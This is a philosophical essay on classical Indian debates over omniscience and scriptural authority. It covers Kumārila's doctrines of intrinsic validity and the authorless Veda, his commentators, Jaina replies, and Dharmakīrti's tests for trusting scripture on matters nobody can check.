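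Kumārila's successor Maṇḍana accepted this. The same essay shows that he gave up most of Kumārila's arguments and, in his *Vidhiviveka*, used Dharmakīrti's own logic to construct another. If a cause is absent, its effect must be absent too, whereas merely failing to see something does not prove that it is absent. An awareness of all things would have to come from a means of knowledge that takes in all things. Maṇḍana argues that no such means exists, because perception depends on what is present, and so there is no such awareness. He can argue this without knowing what everyone has seen, but he relies on the disputed claim that no one's perception could work differently. He also attacked God's omniscience, apparently before any other Mīmāṃsaka, and so extended the criticism to Nyāya.

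Maṇḍana may have conceded more than he needed to. Kumārila could advise people against relying on an omniscient being without proving that none exists. Anyone choosing a guide to dharma needs a reason to trust that guide, and the mere possibility that the guide is omniscient is not a reason. Śāntarakṣita's reply shows that Kumārila cannot rule out an omniscient teacher, but the teacher's followers still have to identify him.

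Buddhists had a better answer to the argument that a dispassionate person would not teach. Dharmakīrti said that speech does not reveal whether the speaker has passions, because a person can also speak out of compassion. Maṇḍana again agreed with him. He defined passion as attachment to qualities that a thing only seems to have, so someone can want to share the truth without passion. Śāntarakṣita added that the Buddha's earlier efforts could keep his teaching going after he no longer formed intentions, as a potter's wheel keeps spinning after the potter lets go. He also answered the suggestion that the voices from the wall came from playful demons, by asking why such demons would produce teachings free of idle talk and violence. This is a reason to think well of the teachings, but it rests on their content rather than on the speaker's omniscience.

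### The Jina

Jainas needed an omniscient teacher more than Buddhists did, because they held that complete knowledge belongs to the soul by nature and appears when the soul rids itself of the karma that covers it. Yoshimizu's *Kumārila on How to Denounce Buddhism as a Heresy* translates a proof by the Jaina philosopher Samantabhadra, who may have written it in about 580. Samantabhadra argues that since minute, vanished and distant things can be inferred, someone perceives them, just as a man on a mountain sees the fire that a man in the valley infers from its smoke.

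The conclusion goes well beyond the example, since different people might perceive different hidden things without anyone perceiving all of them. The argument also begins from what people can infer, and Mīmāṃsakas deny that anyone can infer dharma. They could accept the whole proof and still say that it does not apply to dharma.

Samantabhadra argues that Mahāvīra is the omniscient person because his words conflict with neither reasoning nor scripture. If "scripture" means Jaina scripture, this looks like the circular reasoning that Kumārila found in Buddhism. Kumārila makes the same charge against the Jainas in verses 141–142, saying that they can establish the soul's complete knowledge only from their scripture, and the scripture only from that knowledge. Yoshimizu reports that Fujinaga thinks Kumārila was responding to Samantabhadra.

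Akalaṅka, a Jaina philosopher usually placed in the 8th century, replied that a Jina's omniscience and the scripture do depend on each other, but in a series without a beginning, like seeds and plants. In his view, each Jina became omniscient by following a scripture that an earlier Jina had taught. Mīmāṃsakas can hardly object to a beginningless series, since they believe that teachers have always passed on the Veda in one. But Akalaṅka has only explained how a Jina could have come to know dharma, which gives an outsider who doubts that any Jina knew it no reason to believe that one did. His other main argument was that no one has established anything that rules out an omniscient being. Like Śāntarakṣita's first reply, this supports only the possibility of such a being.

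### Counting insects

Kumārila ridiculed the idea of complete knowledge by asking who could know the number of hairs and atoms in even one body. Dharmakīrti had no wish to defend such knowledge. In the *Pramāṇavārttika* he says that people looking for a teacher should ask whether he knows what they need to do, and that it is of no use to them if he knows how many insects there are. He adds that if seeing far made someone an authority, people should worship vultures. In his view, a teacher is an authority if he knows what to avoid, what to pursue, and the means to each.

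Śāntarakṣita and his pupil Kamalaśīla likewise wanted above all to prove that the Buddha knew the means to heaven and liberation, and they treated his knowledge of everything else as a further result. This makes it much easier to recognize the Buddha as someone who knows those means. A person doesn't have to be omniscient to check whether craving causes suffering, because he can examine his own life and the lives of people around him.

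The narrower claim does not make the Buddha any more acceptable to Kumārila, who objected specifically to the idea of a man who knew dharma and cared little whether he could also count insects. Kumārila can also point out that the Buddha's followers believed him about more than craving. They believed that generosity leads to a good rebirth and killing to a bad one, as in the story of the man who became a bull, and nobody can confirm this by examining his own life. A Buddhist might reply that only liberation matters. But Śāntarakṣita also claimed that the Buddha knew the way to heaven, so he has to argue that a teacher who was right about suffering was right about rebirth too. Vātsyāyana had reasoned in the same way from the reliability of medicine to that of the Veda.

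## The authorless word: why Mīmāṃsā trusts the Veda

Mīmāṃsakas thought Buddhists, Jainas and Naiyāyikas were wrong to look for a speaker who knew dharma and could be relied on to teach it. They argued that words mislead people because speakers lie or get things wrong, so the safest words are those that nobody composed. They believed the Veda consists of such words.

### The argument in steps

Kumārila develops the argument in verses 33–109 of the codanā chapter. He starts with cognition in general and turns to words at verse 62. Applied to the agnihotra, it runs as follows:

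1. Someone who hears "one who desires heaven should offer the agnihotra" forms a definite cognition that the agnihotra leads to heaven.
2. A person may rely on a definite cognition until something overrides it.
3. A cognition is overridden if the person learns that the facts are otherwise, or finds a fault in whatever produced it.
4. When words mislead, the fault is in the speaker, who was ignorant, mistaken or dishonest.
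5. The Veda has no speaker, so nobody can find such a fault in it.
6. No other means of knowledge reaches dharma, so none can show that the Veda is wrong about it.
7. The cognition therefore stands, and the hearer knows that the agnihotra leads to heaven.

Keating, in *Kumārila Bhaṭṭa and Pārthasārathi Miśra on First- and Higher-Order Knowing*, explains the two ways of overriding a cognition. A man who thinks he sees silver may look again and see that it is not silver. A man who sees a shell as yellow may learn that he has an eye disease and infer that the colour came from his eyes. The second way takes longer because the discovery about his eyes is not directly about the shell.

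Step 6 is the exclusion thesis, which Kumārila defended by arguing that neither yogic perception nor inference can reveal dharma. The same arguments imply that no one can use these means to contradict or confirm what the Veda teaches about dharma.

### Understanding a command and believing it

Śabara defends the opening step by claiming that it is contradictory to say a Vedic word "states" something "incorrectly" (translated in Bronkhorst 1997, *Philosophy and Vedic Exegesis in the Mīmāmsā*). To state a thing is to make it known, he says, and nobody can know what is not so. If people understand from the command that the agnihotra results in heaven, they cannot also say that it does not.

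This would make liars infallible too, since their hearers also understand something. Śabara avoids that result by treating human statements separately. He accepts them if the speaker is trustworthy or they concern things that can be perceived. Otherwise, he says, they come only from human understanding and are not a means of knowledge.

But a person can understand a sentence without believing it. A Buddhist understands the command as well as a Brahmin does, but he does not conclude that the agnihotra leads to heaven. A hearer who has only grasped the meaning does not yet have a belief about the rite that intrinsic validity could protect. In *Verbal Testimony*, Dixit similarly doubts that a sentence can be a case of testimony before anyone has judged it true or false.

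A Mīmāṃsaka can reply that people normally believe what they hear unless they have a reason to distrust it. A child whose mother tells her there is milk in the pot does not wait for evidence. On this view, the Buddhist disbelieves the command because of his objections to the Veda, and would believe it if someone answered them. This describes ordinary conversation fairly well, but the child believes because her mother is telling her something, and it is not obvious that she would, or should, believe a sentence that nobody was asserting.

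### Verses 47 and 53

Kumārila states the doctrine of intrinsic validity in verse 47, where he says that all means of knowledge are intrinsically valid because nothing else can produce a capacity that is not already there. In verse 53 he adds that a cognition is valid simply because it is a cognition. It loses this validity when the person learns that the object is different from how it appeared or that the cause of the cognition was faulty.

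Kumārila's main argument is a regress. Suppose a traveller sees a river ahead, and a companion tells him not to trust his eyes until he has shown that they are working. He could test them on a tree he knows, but he would be using the same eyes. He could ask his companion what she sees, but he would then have to show that he had heard her correctly and that she was reliable. Every check is another cognition. If no cognition deserves trust until another confirms it, none ever will, and in the commentators' phrase "the whole world would be blind". If one of the checks deserves trust by itself, Kumārila asks why the original sight of the river does not.

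An opponent reverses the doctrine and argues that cognitions are intrinsically invalid. According to *Means of Valid Cognition Other Than Verbal Testimony*, he says that a cognition is valid only if its cause has some special merit, and that a lack of merit is a mere absence, which nothing has to produce, so invalidity arises by itself. Kumārila answers that a cause lacks merit only when part of it is missing or it contains a defect, and a defect is more than an absence.

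Kumārila also limits doubt, saying in verse 60 that a person should not suspect a fault without evidence of one. A correction may also turn out to be wrong, and then the original cognition recovers its validity. For example, a man may decide that his piece of silver is only shell, then discover that he had looked at it in bad light. Kumārila says that people stop looking after three or four such cognitions. McCrea (2018), in *Justification, Credibility and Truth*, takes this as a rule of thumb, because nothing rules out a later correction.

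The regress argument shows only that people must trust some cognitions without proof. This refutes anyone who demands proof of everything, but a person can accept it and still trust his eyes in daylight more readily than a text about life after death. Kumārila treats sight and the text alike because both produce a definite cognition.

### Does success prove a cognition true?

Nyāya held that validity is extrinsic, meaning that a person learns that a cognition is true from something other than the cognition itself, usually by acting on it successfully. A thirsty man sees what looks like water, walks over and drinks, and his thirst goes away. Jayanta argued that nobody is entitled to call a cognition valid until it has passed this kind of test.

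Pārthasārathi, an 11th-century commentator on Kumārila, describes a Buddhist version of the view. People sometimes seem to see a jar when none is there, so they can be sure a jar is there only when it does what a jar does, such as carrying water.

Kumārila answers that finding water in the jar is just another cognition. If the man has to verify that he saw a jar, he also has to verify that he saw water in it. If he may trust his sight of the water without a test, the opponent must explain why he may not trust his sight of the jar. Kumārila accepts that a test can reveal a mistake, as when a man finds that he cannot carry water in what he called a jar. He denies only that passing a test gives a cognition a better kind of validity than it had at the start.

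A Naiyāyika has a reason for treating the two differently. People often mistake a mirage for water, but nobody has quenched his thirst with one. A man who drinks might be dreaming, so success does not remove every possible doubt, but it does remove his doubt about whether he saw a mirage. Kumārila's own rule seems to allow that doubt, because knowing about mirages is a good reason to be careful in a desert. Nyāya is surely right that a physician has more reason to believe in a remedy that has cured a hundred patients than in one he has just thought of.

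Nobody can test the agnihotra in this way, which is why Naiyāyikas looked for a reliable author. Kumārila believed he could do without one, because the Veda's teaching stands as long as nothing overrides it. Dixit objects that a cognition nobody has proved invalid might still be invalid. Dan Arnold, who wrote the entry on Kumārila in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends the doctrine by arguing that someone with a justified belief is already entitled to think it true, and that it is hard to imagine a better position from which to hold it.

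Arnold's defence is convincing for jars, because a person who is wrong about a jar will probably find out. Keating reports a suggestion by John Taber that relies on this: if a cognition remains unrefuted over the long run, a person may suppose that it is true, since he can suppose that the circumstances that would have exposed it as false do not exist. This does not support trusting the Veda, because if the agnihotra did nothing for people after death, those who perform it would still have exactly the experiences they have now.

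### Uṃveka and Pārthasārathi

Taken literally, verse 53 implies that a man who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver has a valid cognition, since he has a cognition. Kumārila's commentators disagreed about how to deal with this.

Uṃveka, who wrote around 700 CE, took validity to mean truth and applied the doctrine only to true cognitions. He held that the causes of a true cognition, such as healthy eyes and a piece of silver, also make it true, without any additional good quality, and that a cognition is false because of a defect added to its causes.

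Pārthasārathi objected that Uṃveka could not explain verse 53. If validity means truth, the man's cognition of silver was never valid, so it cannot lose its validity when he notices the shell. He also pointed out that Uṃveka's reading undermines the regress argument. A regress follows only if a person must know that a cognition's cause has good qualities before he may believe the cognition, not if the cause merely needs those qualities to produce a true one. Pārthasārathi therefore applied the doctrine to how cognitions appear. Every definite cognition, even a false one, appears true, and a person may rely on it until something overrides it.

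Arnold and Taber both prefer Pārthasārathi's reading. Arnold takes it to separate justification from truth, so that the man who mistook a shell for silver was justified in his belief although he was wrong all along. Both scholars objected that, on Uṃveka's account, people would have to investigate the causes of a cognition before they could know it was true. McCrea shows that this is unfair, because Uṃveka says in his comments on verses 53 and 60 that a rational person does not suspect a fault when nothing has revealed one. Uṃveka and Pārthasārathi would therefore give the man the same advice.

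McCrea prefers the reading of Sucaritamiśra, a commentator most scholars have overlooked, who held that a cognition is valid if it produces a definite conviction. On this reading, the cognition of silver really is valid until the man discovers his mistake. This fits Kumārila's wording more easily than the other two readings do, because Kumārila never distinguishes real from apparent validity. Keating reports that Kei Kataoka doubts anyone can make the whole discussion consistent.

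If Uṃveka is right, a true cognition does not need a virtuous source, so the Veda's lack of a wise author is no objection to it. But a Buddhist wants to know whether the Veda's teaching is true, and an account of how true cognitions arise does not show that. Pārthasārathi made this complaint. He argued that opponents do not accept the Veda as a means of knowledge, so they would not apply a doctrine about genuine means of knowledge to it.

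On Pārthasārathi's reading, anyone who understands the command may rely on it at once, and the critic has to find grounds for rejecting it. But someone who hears a Buddhist sermon against killing goats may rely on that at once too. Sucaritamiśra's reading weakens the Veda's position further, because it reduces validity to being convincing and not yet refuted. McCrea suggests that Pārthasārathi disliked Sucaritamiśra's reading for this reason.

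On all of these readings, a Mīmāṃsaka has to answer his critics. Keating points out that a Buddhist's argument against the Veda gives the Mīmāṃsaka a reason for doubt, and Kumārila held that a doubtful cognition is not valid. Repeating the command will not remove the doubt, so the Mīmāṃsaka has to reason about the Veda. Kumārila's argument is that the Veda has no author.

### The relation between words and meanings

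Jaimini prepares for this in aphorism 1.1.5, where he calls the relation between words and meanings original (autpattika). He says that instruction in words gives knowledge of dharma and does not fail even about things nobody has perceived, and that this instruction is a means of knowledge because it is independent.

The Vedānta philosopher Yāmuna explains what "independent" means when he sets out this view in the *Āgamaprāmāṇya*. A person's statement has authority only if he has already established the fact by some other means of knowledge. For example, a neighbour's report that a bridge is down is only as reliable as his observation of it. The Veda does not report what anyone perceived or inferred, so its authority does not depend on whether someone perceived or inferred correctly.

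If people had assigned words their meanings, those who hear the Veda would still depend on those people to understand it. Kumārila therefore challenged his opponents to describe how anyone could have given a word its meaning for the first time. Someone would have had to point to an animal and say, "Let us call this a cow." His listener could follow him only if she already understood some words, or at least knew that a person can mean something by a sound. The supposed first use of language would therefore have needed an earlier one. Arnold compares this argument with Ludwig Wittgenstein's criticism of Augustine, who described children learning to speak as if they already had one language and were learning another.

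The argument works against the theory that people founded language by agreement, but language could have begun without an agreement. If monkeys often cry out in a certain way when they see a leopard, others can learn to climb a tree at the sound without any monkey having decided what it means. Human speech could have developed gradually from habits like these, so language could have had a beginning without a first act of naming.

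Kumārila also held that the individual sounds of speech are eternal, and that a speaker merely makes them audible. Śabara had noted that people say someone has uttered the word "cow" eight times, not that he has uttered eight words. Buddhists argued that sound is impermanent because people produce it, as they produce jars. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since the Sanskrit word *śabda* can mean language or an audible sound. A speaker who repeats "cow" makes a new noise each time but uses the same word. This is a good reason to distinguish words from noises, but it does not show that words have always existed.

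Even if words were eternal, the Veda might not be. Kālidāsa wrote his poem *Kumārasambhava* in words he had learned from others, but he was still its author because he chose and arranged them. A fixed relation between words and meanings doesn't make a sentence true either, since liars use the same words as honest people. Jaimini could conclude from his aphorism at most that the Veda's meaning does not depend on human convention, and Dharmakīrti argued that without a speaker nobody could know what the Veda meant.

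### The missing author

Mīmāṃsakas therefore had to show that nobody arranged the words of the Veda. *Sur l'éternité du Veda*, a study in French of Dharmakīrti's replies, distinguishes two of their arguments. One is that nobody remembers an author. The other is based on how Brahmins transmit the text. Every student today learns the Veda from a teacher who learned it from another teacher, and Kumārila concludes that this was always so. But students also learn the epic *Mahābhārata* from teachers, and this does not prove that it had no author.

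In verses 2088–2095 of the *Tattvasaṃgraha*, Śāntarakṣita gives a longer Mīmāṃsaka argument that goes through the means of knowledge in turn. Nobody perceives an author of the Veda, and nobody can infer one without having observed the necessary connection. Human texts have no authority of their own on the question, and even the law book of Manu is true only because of the Veda. Comparison does not reveal an author, because nobody alive resembles him. Postulation does not either, because nothing about the Veda is impossible without him. The Mīmāṃsaka concludes by non-apprehension that there was no author.

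Failing to perceive an author of the Veda proves nothing under Dharmakīrti's distinction between two kinds of failure to perceive, since nobody would expect to perceive a man who died long before they were born. The Mīmāṃsaka adds that if the Veda had an author, nobody could establish its validity, but this argument persuades only someone who already believes that the Veda is valid.

The argument from memory is better. People spent a great deal on sacrifices, and if they did so on someone's word, they had good reason to remember him. Śabara makes a similar point about language. Students who use the technical terms that the grammarian Pāṇini invented know that they are following him.

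Jayarāśi, a sceptic usually dated to around 800, had no rival scripture to promote. According to an essay in *Aspect of Jainology Part 2*, he objected that people also forget who built wells and public shelters, yet nobody thinks these are eternal. *Jayarāśi's Criticism of Verbal Testimony* lists his arguments, including that words have no relation to meanings and that a trustworthy speaker does not make a statement reliable.

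A Mīmāṃsaka might answer that a sacrificer must trust whoever told him about heaven, while someone can drink from a well without trusting its builder. A family remedy is a closer comparison. Somebody must have tried it first, but later generations use it because their parents did, and they may still trust it after forgetting where it came from. Brahmins could have come to trust the Veda in the same way.

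The Veda also seems to mention particular people and events. Bronkhorst's examples include a statement that the god Prajāpati extracted his own omentum, a fold of fat in the abdomen, and one addressed to the god Indra, "We grasped your right hand". Others contain names that normally mean "son of Pravāhaṇa" and "son of Uddālaka". A text that mentions a man's son was presumably composed after the man lived. Śabara gives the names other meanings. He treats the statement about Prajāpati like the Veda's other stories, and says openly that a historical reference would expose the Veda to the charge of having a beginning.

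Śabara normally prefers the most direct interpretation of a Vedic sentence, but Bronkhorst notes that the doctrine of authorlessness forces him to abandon it when a passage seems to refer to history. He may do this if he has already shown that the Veda has no author. He cannot then cite the lack of historical references as evidence of authorlessness, because that lack results from his own way of reading.

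Bronkhorst traces both authorlessness and intrinsic validity to this practice of direct reading. Śabara rejected one interpretation because it required the reader to make an effort to recall an earlier passage, so the result would come from human understanding and no longer be Vedic. If a reader's mind can interfere with the Veda, an author's mind could have done so from the beginning. This helps explain why Mīmāṃsakas did not want even a perfect God as the author.

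Like Jayanta, the Jaina commentator Malliṣeṇa thought that every text must have an author. In the *Syadvada Manjari* he adds that even if people heard a text sounding by itself, they could suspect an invisible speaker. Kumārila would have difficulty rejecting this suspicion, because he had raised it himself about the voices that came out of the walls near the Buddha.

### No faults, but no virtues either

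If the Veda has no author, it contains no author's lies or mistakes, but it also draws on no author's knowledge of heaven. People trust a doctor because she knows about diseases, not just because she has no wish to deceive them.

Mīmāṃsakas replied that a speaker's good qualities do not make his statement valid. *Karma Mimansa* explains that they only assure the listener that the corresponding faults are absent. If a doctor is competent and honest, her patient can be confident that ignorance and deceit have not spoiled her advice. The Veda needs no such assurance because it has no author who could have been ignorant or deceitful.

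This account works well for perception, since good eyesight may be no more than eyesight without defects, but it is less plausible for testimony. An ignorant speaker is unreliable because he lacks knowledge, and removing the speaker does not supply that knowledge. If the wind blew sand into letters that read "there is gold under this tree", the message would have no dishonest or mistaken author, but it would still give nobody a reason to dig.

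A Mīmāṃsaka could say that the marks in the sand are not a sentence, because they came about by accident. But he holds that words have meaning without anyone intending it, so it is hard to see why these words should mean nothing. He could also say that accident is a fault in the cause. Then a text can be unreliable without an unreliable speaker, and he has to show that the Veda is free from this kind of fault too. If the Veda is eternal, it did not come about by accident, but an eternal sentence could still be false.

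The regress Pārthasārathi mentions shows only that a hearer can sometimes believe what he hears without first checking the source for good qualities. A source without knowledge might still make true statements about heaven only by luck.

### Anonymous texts and rival scriptures

The argument also seems to justify trusting any text whose author nobody knows. Suppose someone finds an old palm leaf with the sentence "one who desires heaven should never kill a goat". Nobody can find a fault in its author or check its claim about heaven.

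Kumārila can reply that an unknown author is still an author, and may have been a fool. This answers the palm-leaf example, but it makes the Veda harder to defend, because much of the evidence that the Veda has no author is that nobody knows of one. He can add that Brahmins have recited it from teacher to student for as long as anyone remembers. But any people with an ancient oral tradition of unknown origin could say the same of theirs, and if theirs forbade the sacrifices that the Veda commands, the same reasoning would support both traditions.

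Arnold argues that intrinsic validity and authorlessness are logically independent, since the modern philosopher William Alston used a theory of knowledge very similar to Kumārila's to defend belief in God, which Kumārila opposed. A Mīmāṃsaka who held only intrinsic validity would be entitled to believe the Veda at first hearing, but a Jaina would be equally entitled to believe the Jina. If he held only authorlessness, he would have a text that contains no lies, but would still need a reason to think that what it says is true.

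Kumārila relies on both when scriptures disagree. According to the Veda, a man who sacrifices a goat will go to heaven, but the Jina warns that he will go to hell. A hearer who at first believes both statements cannot go on doing so, because they contradict each other. Kumārila would reject the Jina's warning because it comes from a human being. But his own rule forbids him to suspect a fault without evidence, so he cannot reject it merely because human beings sometimes make mistakes. He has to maintain that no human being could have known what happens to the sacrificer after death. If his arguments against yogis show only that such knowledge is unproven, the hearer is left with two contradictory scriptures and no proof that the Jina was wrong.

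## Scripture as a kind of inference: the Buddhist epistemologists

When two scriptures contradict each other about sacrifice, people need some way to choose between them. The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti proposed that they test each scripture on matters they can check. If one passes, they should follow it on matters they cannot check. He developed this proposal from a remark by his predecessor Dignāga, who had denied that testimony is a separate means of knowledge.

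### From words to the speaker's mind

Dignāga held that perception and inference are the only means of knowledge because there are only two kinds of thing to know. Hayes (2009) explains in *Can human beings receive knowledge from non-human sources?* that people perceive particulars, such as the exact shade of blue in front of them. They infer general properties, which the mind forms by overlooking small differences between particulars. What people learn from words is general too, so Dignāga classed it with inference.

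Earlier Buddhists had regularly counted scripture as a third means of knowledge. According to *La doctrine métareligieuse de Dharmakīrti*, a chapter of a French study by Vincent Eltschinger, Dignāga seems to have been the first Buddhist teacher to classify it as a kind of inference.

Dharmakīrti held that one thing is a sign of another only if it is the other's effect, as smoke is of fire, or could not be what it is without the other, as being a śiṃśapā requires being a tree. Words are effects of the speaker's wish to say something. If a woman announces that the ferry has stopped running, her neighbour can infer that she wants him to think so. He cannot infer from her words alone that it has stopped, because she might say the same thing if she were mistaken or wanted to keep him at home. In verse 1.213 of the *Pramāṇavārttika*, his main work, Dharmakīrti concludes that words have no necessary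 connection with things and show only what the speaker means.

The neighbour has to do more to learn about the ferry. According to Hayes, someone who hears the Buddha's teaching must infer from the words what the Buddha believed, then establish that he was sincere, and then establish that his beliefs were correct. The last step requires a way to check those beliefs that does not assume the Buddha's wisdom.

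Dharmakīrti's opponents could object that conversation does not feel like inference. The neighbour hears the news, thinks about the ferry and changes his plans without considering the woman's state of mind. That is probably what usually happens, but if someone asked him why he believed her, he would talk about what she knew and whether she was honest, which fits Dharmakīrti's account well.

### Dignāga's half-verse

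The account seems to conflict with a half-verse in Dignāga's own *Pramāṇasamuccaya*, where he says that a trustworthy person's words count as inference because, like inference, they are reliable. This suggests that such words can inform people about heaven, not only about what the speaker thinks of it.

Dignāga's own explanation is so brief that Eltschinger advises great caution in interpreting it. Dignāga seems to say that a trustworthy person has perceived whatever he speaks about, including heaven. Scholars do not know whether Dignāga was giving his own opinion or that of the Vaiśeṣikas.

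Dharmakīrti has an opponent quote the half-verse against him. His reply begins a digression of more than a hundred verses, most of them against Mīmāṃsā, in the first chapter of the *Pramāṇavārttika*. Eltschinger studies and partly translates this digression in *Penser l'autorité des Écritures*.

The reply begins with the concession that a person cannot live without relying on some scripture. People learn from scriptures that certain actions bring great benefits or misfortunes, although they cannot see these results. The commentators' examples, given in Eltschinger's *Traduction française annotée de PVSV 107,14–141,17*, are heaven for those who give up violent intentions and hell for those who do not. People also find nothing that rules such results out. Dharmakīrti held that something remote may exist even if perception, inference and scripture all fail to reveal it.

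Cārvākas evidently lived without scripture, so the concession is too strong as it stands. But a Cārvāka cannot show that the warnings about violence are false, and he takes a risk if he ignores them. Dharmakīrti advises people who are going to act on a scripture to examine it first.

### Three kinds of object

Dharmakīrti divides the objects of possible knowledge into three classes. Tillemans, in *Scripture, Logic, Language*, calls the last class "radically inaccessible".

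| Class of object | Examples | How ordinary people can learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptible | colours, pots, pleasure and pain | perception |
| Imperceptible but inferable | impermanence, the absence of a self | ordinary inference |
| Radically inaccessible | the heavens, the detailed results of actions | scripture-based inference |

In an ordinary inference, a person sees smoke and concludes that there is fire. Dharmakīrti's standard example is that sound is impermanent because causes produce it. Whether such an inference is correct depends only on the facts, not on what anyone believes or who has taught it. A scripture-based inference uses a passage of scripture as its reason, and Dharmakīrti allows this only for objects of the last class. In his view, a Mīmāṃsaka who quotes a text to show that sound is eternal is using the wrong method, because reasoning can settle that question.

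### Crow's teeth and the three tests

Dharmakīrti says that a treatise deserves examination only if it meets three conditions. Its statements must be connected to one another, unlike the list "ten pomegranates, six cakes, a bowl". Its method must be one that people can carry out, which rules out advice to cure poison by wearing the jewel from the hood of Takṣaka, a serpent king. It must also concern something people have reason to want, which a study of crows' teeth does not.

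A treatise that meets these conditions then faces three tests, which Dharmakīrti states in verse 1.215:

1. **Perception must not contradict it.** Buddhist scripture treats colours, pleasure, pain, desire and cognition as things people are directly aware of, and Dharmakīrti thinks they are. He thinks the Sāṃkhya school fails this test by claiming that sounds are made of pleasure, pain and the like, because nobody hears these in a sound.
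2. **Ordinary inference must not contradict it.** If it presents something as open to proof, as Buddhist scripture presents the Four Noble Truths, reasoning must bear this out. If it denies that something can be proved, such as a permanent self, reasoning must not prove it.
3. **Its teachings about inaccessible matters must not contradict one another.** Suppose that a scripture defines demerit as passions such as desire and hostility, together with the acts they cause. It would be inconsistent if it also recommended removing demerit by bathing in a river, making offerings into fire or fasting, since none of these removes a passion.

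The examples make the tests look easier for a Buddhist to pass than for anyone else. A Vaiśeṣika believes that people perceive substances and motions, so he would say that the Buddhists are wrong about perception. The tests therefore cannot replace the long arguments between the schools about what people perceive and can prove. The last test also works only against someone who accepts the definition of demerit. A Brahmin who bathes in the Ganges to remove demerit is consistent if he thinks demerit is a stain left by forbidden acts, whatever the person felt when he did them.

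The Veda is an odd case if only its injunctions count, as Śabara held. A set of injunctions can hardly fail the first two tests. But it also contains no checkable claims that people could have found to be true, and Dharmakīrti needs such claims for the next step.

### From what people can check to what they cannot

In verse 1.216 Dharmakīrti argues that if a scripture has proved reliable about what people can perceive and infer, they may infer that it is also reliable about inaccessible things, because those teachings come from the same trustworthy source. In the next verse he suggests a narrower basis for this inference, the scripture's reliability about what matters most. For Buddhists this was the Four Noble Truths, which he believed he could prove.

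Tillemans finds a similar argument in the earlier Buddhist Āryadeva, who told people who doubted the Buddha's teaching on hidden matters to consider the Buddha's teaching on emptiness. In his 6th-century commentary on Āryadeva, Dharmapāla imagines critics who find the Buddha's miracles hard to believe. He answers that reasoning can confirm what the Buddha taught about emptiness, and that this should give people confidence in the rest. Āryadeva also argued that rival teachers were wrong about things people can examine, so nobody should trust them about things that are harder to know.

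The inference has the same weakness as Vātsyāyana's argument from medicine, since a teacher may understand craving without knowing where a generous person will be reborn.

Dharmakīrti knew that such arguments are weak, because he criticized one. An older Mīmāṃsaka had argued that the whole Veda is true because part of it is clearly true, such as the statement that fire is a remedy for cold. Dharmakīrti compares him to someone who finds that a few grains of rice are cooked and concludes that the whole pot is. The conclusion is usually right, but some grains may still be hard. The argument also fails to meet Dharmakīrti's own conditions for a sign, because a scripture's being right about suffering is not an effect of its being right about heaven, and it could be right about suffering but wrong about heaven.

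### "There is no certainty from this"

Dharmakīrti therefore does not claim that scripture-based inference is a genuine means of knowledge. In a passage that Tillemans translates, he says that people accept this account of scripture for lack of any other way, and adds, "There is no certainty from this." He says that Dignāga, in his half-verse, called trust in scripture an inference because people have no other access to such things. The commentators Śākyabuddhi and Karṇakagomin explain that Dignāga was thinking of people's need to act, not granting scripture real authority as a means of knowledge.

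In another passage, which Eltschinger considers a remarkable summary of his position, Dharmakīrti argues that a person who looks for a scripture must be ignorant, because anyone who had found the truth would not need a teacher. But an ignorant person cannot tell which teachers have the hidden qualities that would make them reliable. He has heard people speak of things that turned out not to exist, so he should have some doubt even about a speaker whom he has never found to be wrong.

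The doubter still has a reason to prefer one scripture to another. If he follows one that has passed the tests, he may turn out to be right, and Dharmakīrti thinks this is better than following one he has already found to conflict with perception or inference. Śāntarakṣita's pupil Kamalaśīla later defended people who act on this basis against the charge of irrationality, arguing that they have to act on some scripture and have chosen the only sensible way to do it.

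This is a reasonable way to make a decision. Suppose a patient has a disease nobody has treated before and must choose between two physicians. If one has cured many other diseases and the other has killed most of his patients, the patient should go to the first, although he does not know that the treatment will work. But he has less reason to trust that physician the less the new disease resembles the old ones, and life after death resembles nothing on which people have tested the Buddha. It also matters how much harm the advice does if it is wrong. Someone who gives up violence for fear of hell loses little if there is no hell, but a goat killed to help a man reach heaven has died for nothing if heaven does not exist.

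Some later Buddhists were more confident than Dharmakīrti. Tibetan scholars called the tests the "threefold analysis", and Gyaltsap Je (1364–1432) presented passing it as formal proof that the Buddha's word about inaccessible things is reliable. Tibetan logic manuals then classified such reasons with the other valid ones. Dharmakīrti's view seems better, since passing the tests shows only that nobody has found the scripture to be wrong.

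### Agreement with Mīmāṃsā

Dharmakīrti and Kumārila agree that ordinary people cannot work out the detailed results of actions by reasoning. Dharmakīrti thinks people can infer that craving leads to suffering, but not that a particular gift leads to a particular heaven. He would have given the boy watching his father's agnihotra the same answer as Kumārila did.

Eltschinger goes further and says that, for Dharmakīrti, everything about morality, ritual, the afterlife and liberation is known only from scripture. This seems too strong, because the Four Noble Truths are about liberation and Dharmakīrti thought he could prove them. In his view, scripture is necessary for what the proofs do not cover, including most of what a layperson would want to know about their next life.

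The two philosophers explain the limit differently. As Eltschinger points out, Dharmakīrti regards it as part of people's ordinary condition, which the Buddha overcame. Saying that human nature itself imposes the limit would mean adopting Mīmāṃsā's theory of knowledge.

Kumārila and Dharmakīrti also draw opposite conclusions from the lack of any other means of knowledge. For Kumārila, it puts the Veda's teaching beyond refutation. For Dharmakīrti, it is a reason for caution, because if nobody can refute a teaching about heaven, nobody can confirm it either. He seems to be right about this, but it also means that although he can tell a Brahmin that the agnihotra has less support than Buddhist practice, he cannot say he knows that it does not lead to heaven.

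### Offer the agnihotra, or eat dog's flesh

Mīmāṃsakas hold that the Veda has no speaker. If words reveal only what a speaker means, it is hard to see what anyone could learn from it. Dharmakīrti develops this objection at the end of his excursus. Eltschinger, Krasser and Taber (2012) translate the excursus into English in *Can the Veda speak?* and summarize the argument as a dilemma. If the Veda has no author, there is no intention behind it, so it is meaningless. If it still has a meaning, that meaning must be imperceptible to the senses.

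Dharmakīrti had prepared for this by arguing that words have meaning only by human agreement. His example, translated into Japanese in *ダルマキールティの聖典観* ("Dharmakīrti's view of scripture"), is a sentence promising heaven to those who behave well. People could agree to use the word "heaven" for something else, which would make the sentence false even if no one had composed it. A text without an author is therefore still open to human error. If the human agreement were removed too, nobody would understand the text.

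Mīmāṃsakas denied that agreement plays this role, since they thought that words and meanings have always belonged together. Dharmakīrti then asks how anyone knows which meanings belong to the words of the Veda. In verse 1.317 he rejects three possible answers. A person with ordinary passions cannot discover the meaning by himself, he cannot learn it from another person, who is in the same position, and the Veda does not explain its own meaning. Dharmakīrti makes good use here of Mīmāṃsā's principle that no human being has ever had more than the usual faculties, since it also applies to Jaimini and Śabara.

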